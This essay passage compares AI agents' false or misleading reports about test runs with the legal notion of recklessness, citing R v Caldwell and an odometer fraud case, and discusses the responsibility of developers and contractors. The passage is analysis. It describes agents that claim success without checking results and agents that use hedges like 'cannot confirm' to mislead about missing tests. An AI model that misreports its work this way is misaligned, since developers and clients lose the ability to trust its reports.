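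An unsupported claim resembles legal recklessness. The agent that never opened the test output registered that it didn't know the result and still reported success. A reward-shaped belief doesn't fit, because the agent that misread the log registered no doubt. English law once had a wider idea of recklessness, from *R v Caldwell*, which covered people who gave no thought to an obvious risk. That would come closer to a reward-shaped belief, but it did not apply to deception, so the analogy still separates the two forms of reward-correlated error.

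The old law also suggests that training models to hedge carries a risk. In one case, a man who had altered a car's odometer told the buyer, truthfully, that the mileage shown might be wrong. The court upheld his conviction because he also claimed not to know whether the reading was correct. An agent that has registered that nine tests are missing and says it "cannot confirm" a full run would be misleading the developer in much the same way. A grader that rewards every expression of doubt could teach models to do this.

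The analogy only partly applies to models. A model can have information that a result is unknown and make the claim anyway, which has the structure of recklessness. But the offence also required dishonesty and an intention to keep someone else's property, and it applied to people whom a court could punish. A model has no property or liberty to lose. Developers can change its behaviour through training, but they can do that just as readily after an honest mistake as after a reckless claim.

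The comparison is easier to apply to people. Suppose a contractor knows that an agent often reports test runs it hasn't completed, but forwards its "all tests pass" message to a client without checking. The contractor knows the statement may be false, whether or not the agent registered this. A developer might also assure buyers that the agent's reports are reliable, knowing that its graders never verified them. That assurance could be reckless even if every false report came from a sincere misreading. A developer who sells the same agent but publishes its error rate and warns users to check its reports is in a better position.

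The responsibility of the people involved depends mainly on what they knew about the agent's errors and what they told others. A manufacturer that knows its bathroom scales read two kilos too low has to warn its customers or fix the scales, whether the fault came from a bad spring or a biased test at the factory.
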